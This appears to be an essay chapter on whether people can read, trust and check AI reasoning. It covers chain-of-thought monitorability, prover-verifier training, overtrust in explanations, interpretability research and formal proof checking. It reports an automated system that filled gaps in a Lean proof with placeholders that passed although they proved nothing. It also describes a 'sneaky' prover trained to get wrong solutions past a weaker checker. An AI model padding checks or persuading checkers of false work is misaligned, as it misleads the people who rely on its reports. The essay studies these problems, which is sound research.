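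OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times, so it can do more of its work without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until no one could read a model's reasoning steps. Their concern was not that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If so, whether people can read a model's reasoning would depend on how companies design it, and competition might push them toward designs that make it unreadable.

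Making a model's reasoning legible can have a drawback. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The stronger model alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. The checker was then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

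As the rounds went on, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions. This result was better than the one Wen and colleagues got by training on people's approval, probably because the helpful prover was not rewarded for convincing mistakes. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded it for correctness alone, so a developer who wants the highest score has a reason to skip this training. School mathematics also has an answer key, which is needed to detect when the sneaky prover has cheated.

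### When readable reasoning invites trust

Making reasoning readable could also make people trust it too much. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this happens in two stages. A text that begins "First, I identify the relevant variables" resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers start to see the system as something that could make a judgement for them. That alone is no reason to defer to it, just as a stranger's ability to think is no reason to let them calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe the system is cleverer or better informed than they are, and a long history of presenting computers as objective and superhuman encourages that belief.

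Lack and colleagues support this argument with studies of other kinds of explanation, mostly in medicine, rather than an experiment of their own. In one, clinicians saw an AI system's advice and explanations of it, and many failed to notice when the explanations conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't". In a study of skin diagnosis, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes, while experienced doctors resisted them better.

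These clinicians seem to have inferred superior knowledge from a false explanation. Their remark would make more sense about a surprising move by Deep Blue, which had a record of winning. A reader who treats every error as a sign of superior knowledge cannot discover that the system is wrong.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. They would judge a medical AI as doctors judge a drug, by whether trials show that patients do better, even if nobody knows exactly how it works. They also point out that people may still accept a wrong answer when the model faithfully explains how it reached it. The case for trials is strong, but the case against showing reasons needs a direct test. Researchers could give people the same right and wrong answers with and without the chain of thought, and count how often they accept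 each. In a similar study by Shi and colleagues, people caught fewer of an AI's mistakes when they were given both its suggested answers and its reasons, but the suggestions alone may have caused this.

### Looking inside the network

Even honest written reasoning leaves out the calculations that produce each word. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those calculations do. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a conjecture by Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, about how this task changes as networks improve. Olah's conjecture is that very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat better ones are harder because they rely on muddled concepts that only partly fit the world. Networks near human level would be easier to interpret again, since they would have learned sharp concepts much like people's own. Networks far above that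 level would be hard to interpret because they would use concepts that people don't have.

A small network can use an unfamiliar method that people with the right knowledge can still understand. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes one that researchers trained to do arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. They found that it had learned, without being taught the method, to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Park points out that the researchers could recognise the method only because they already knew the mathematics, so how clear a network is depends partly on what the person examining it knows.

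Evidence from image recognition doesn't fit the rising part of Olah's curve very well. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that strongly activated one part of a network, then asked them to guess which of two new pictures would activate it too. If people guess well, that part probably responds to something they can recognise. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret, and none of the modern ones they tested was easier than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. A supporter of the conjecture could reply that these networks had already passed the point where networks are easiest to interpret. It is hard to tell whether this is right without a way to define human level for a network that only labels pictures.

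If the falling part of the curve is right, superhuman networks should be full of alien concepts. The best evidence concerns AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts, such as which side has more material, could be read from its internal activity. So a network can be superhuman and still contain much that people recognise. But a search for human concepts can find only those, so this result doesn't show how much else the network contained.

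### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished positions where it chose one plan from positions where it preferred another. They kept patterns that appeared in AlphaZero's own games but weren't typical of human games. They also required each pattern to be teachable. To test this, they trained a weaker network on positions that illustrated the pattern, then checked whether the weaker network chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

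Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. Next they studied those positions with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to these unusual positions, or from easier positions in the last stage. Four players are also too few to show how large the gain would usually be. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could improve by learning what AlphaZero tends to do without understanding why it works.

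Even so, this is rare direct evidence that people can learn something from a mind far better than theirs at the task. The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for the concepts. The result is weaker evidence about what people can't learn, because Schut and colleagues had removed every concept they couldn't teach to a weaker network, and they taught the rest to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero may have other concepts that no grandmaster could learn this way, and a club player might learn nothing from the same positions.

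People already trust moves by chess programs that even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears that science could likewise end up with theories that predict experiments extremely well but that nobody understands. Scientists would find it hard to say when such a theory might fail or to apply its ideas to another subject, and they might need AI systems to explain what other AI systems had found.

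### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians have faced a version of this problem for fifty years. Suppose someone wants to colour a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours, and each country is in one piece. Six colours are enough, and the reason is fairly easy to see. A formula of Leonhard Euler's implies that every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. We can remove that country, then remove another such country from what remains, and continue until only six are left. We give each of those six its own colour and put the others back in reverse order. Each returning country touches at most five coloured ones, so one of the six colours is always free.

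Four colours are also enough, but the only known proofs are far longer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, case by case, that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing a fifth colour, so no such map exists. Many mathematicians were uneasy because no person could check all the cases by hand.

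In 1997 another team cut the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished translating the proof into the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. This removed nearly all reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, but it didn't make the reason any easier to see. A reader could explain the six-colour proof to a friend, but can mostly just report that every case in the four-colour proof worked out.

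A proof assistant thus lets a reader check a proof with almost no need to follow it. She still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, which can take expertise. If someone defines "map" to cover only maps with three countries, the program will confirm that four colours are enough, but the result will apply only to those maps.

AI systems have begun to produce proofs that raise the same questions. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given some number of points on a plane. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, but four points that form two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as points are added, and mathematicians believed the conjecture for eighty years. On 20 May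 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory, a part of mathematics distant from this kind of geometry.

The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that confirmed the argument and rewrote it for human readers. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the argument to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it. Park says the mathematicians had to discuss, simplify and improve it before others could use it. In this case, a machine found something that people had missed for decades, and experts could follow it once they saw it. That is encouraging for those who think people can understand anything understandable, though the machine had built its proof from theories that people had already developed.

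Checking the same result by machine was harder than reading it. Proof assistants rely on libraries in which people have already translated known mathematics into formal language. Park reports that one team used an automated system to put the disproof into Lean, a widely used proof assistant, but the library lacked the number theory it needed. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed a version, but it assumed two of the deepest results without proving them, so Lean could confirm only that the conclusion holds if those two results do. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe both results, so the disproof isn't in doubt, but those reasons come from human work that Lean didn't check.

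On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Even at one manuscript a week, an expert would need about 14 years to get through them all, and the unit-distance result alone had occupied nine mathematicians. So outside mathematicians can't yet have confirmed or rejected more than a small part of the collection. When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, they can start by checking what the formal statement assumes and whether it matches the claim. They could then accept the result long before anyone understood why it was true.
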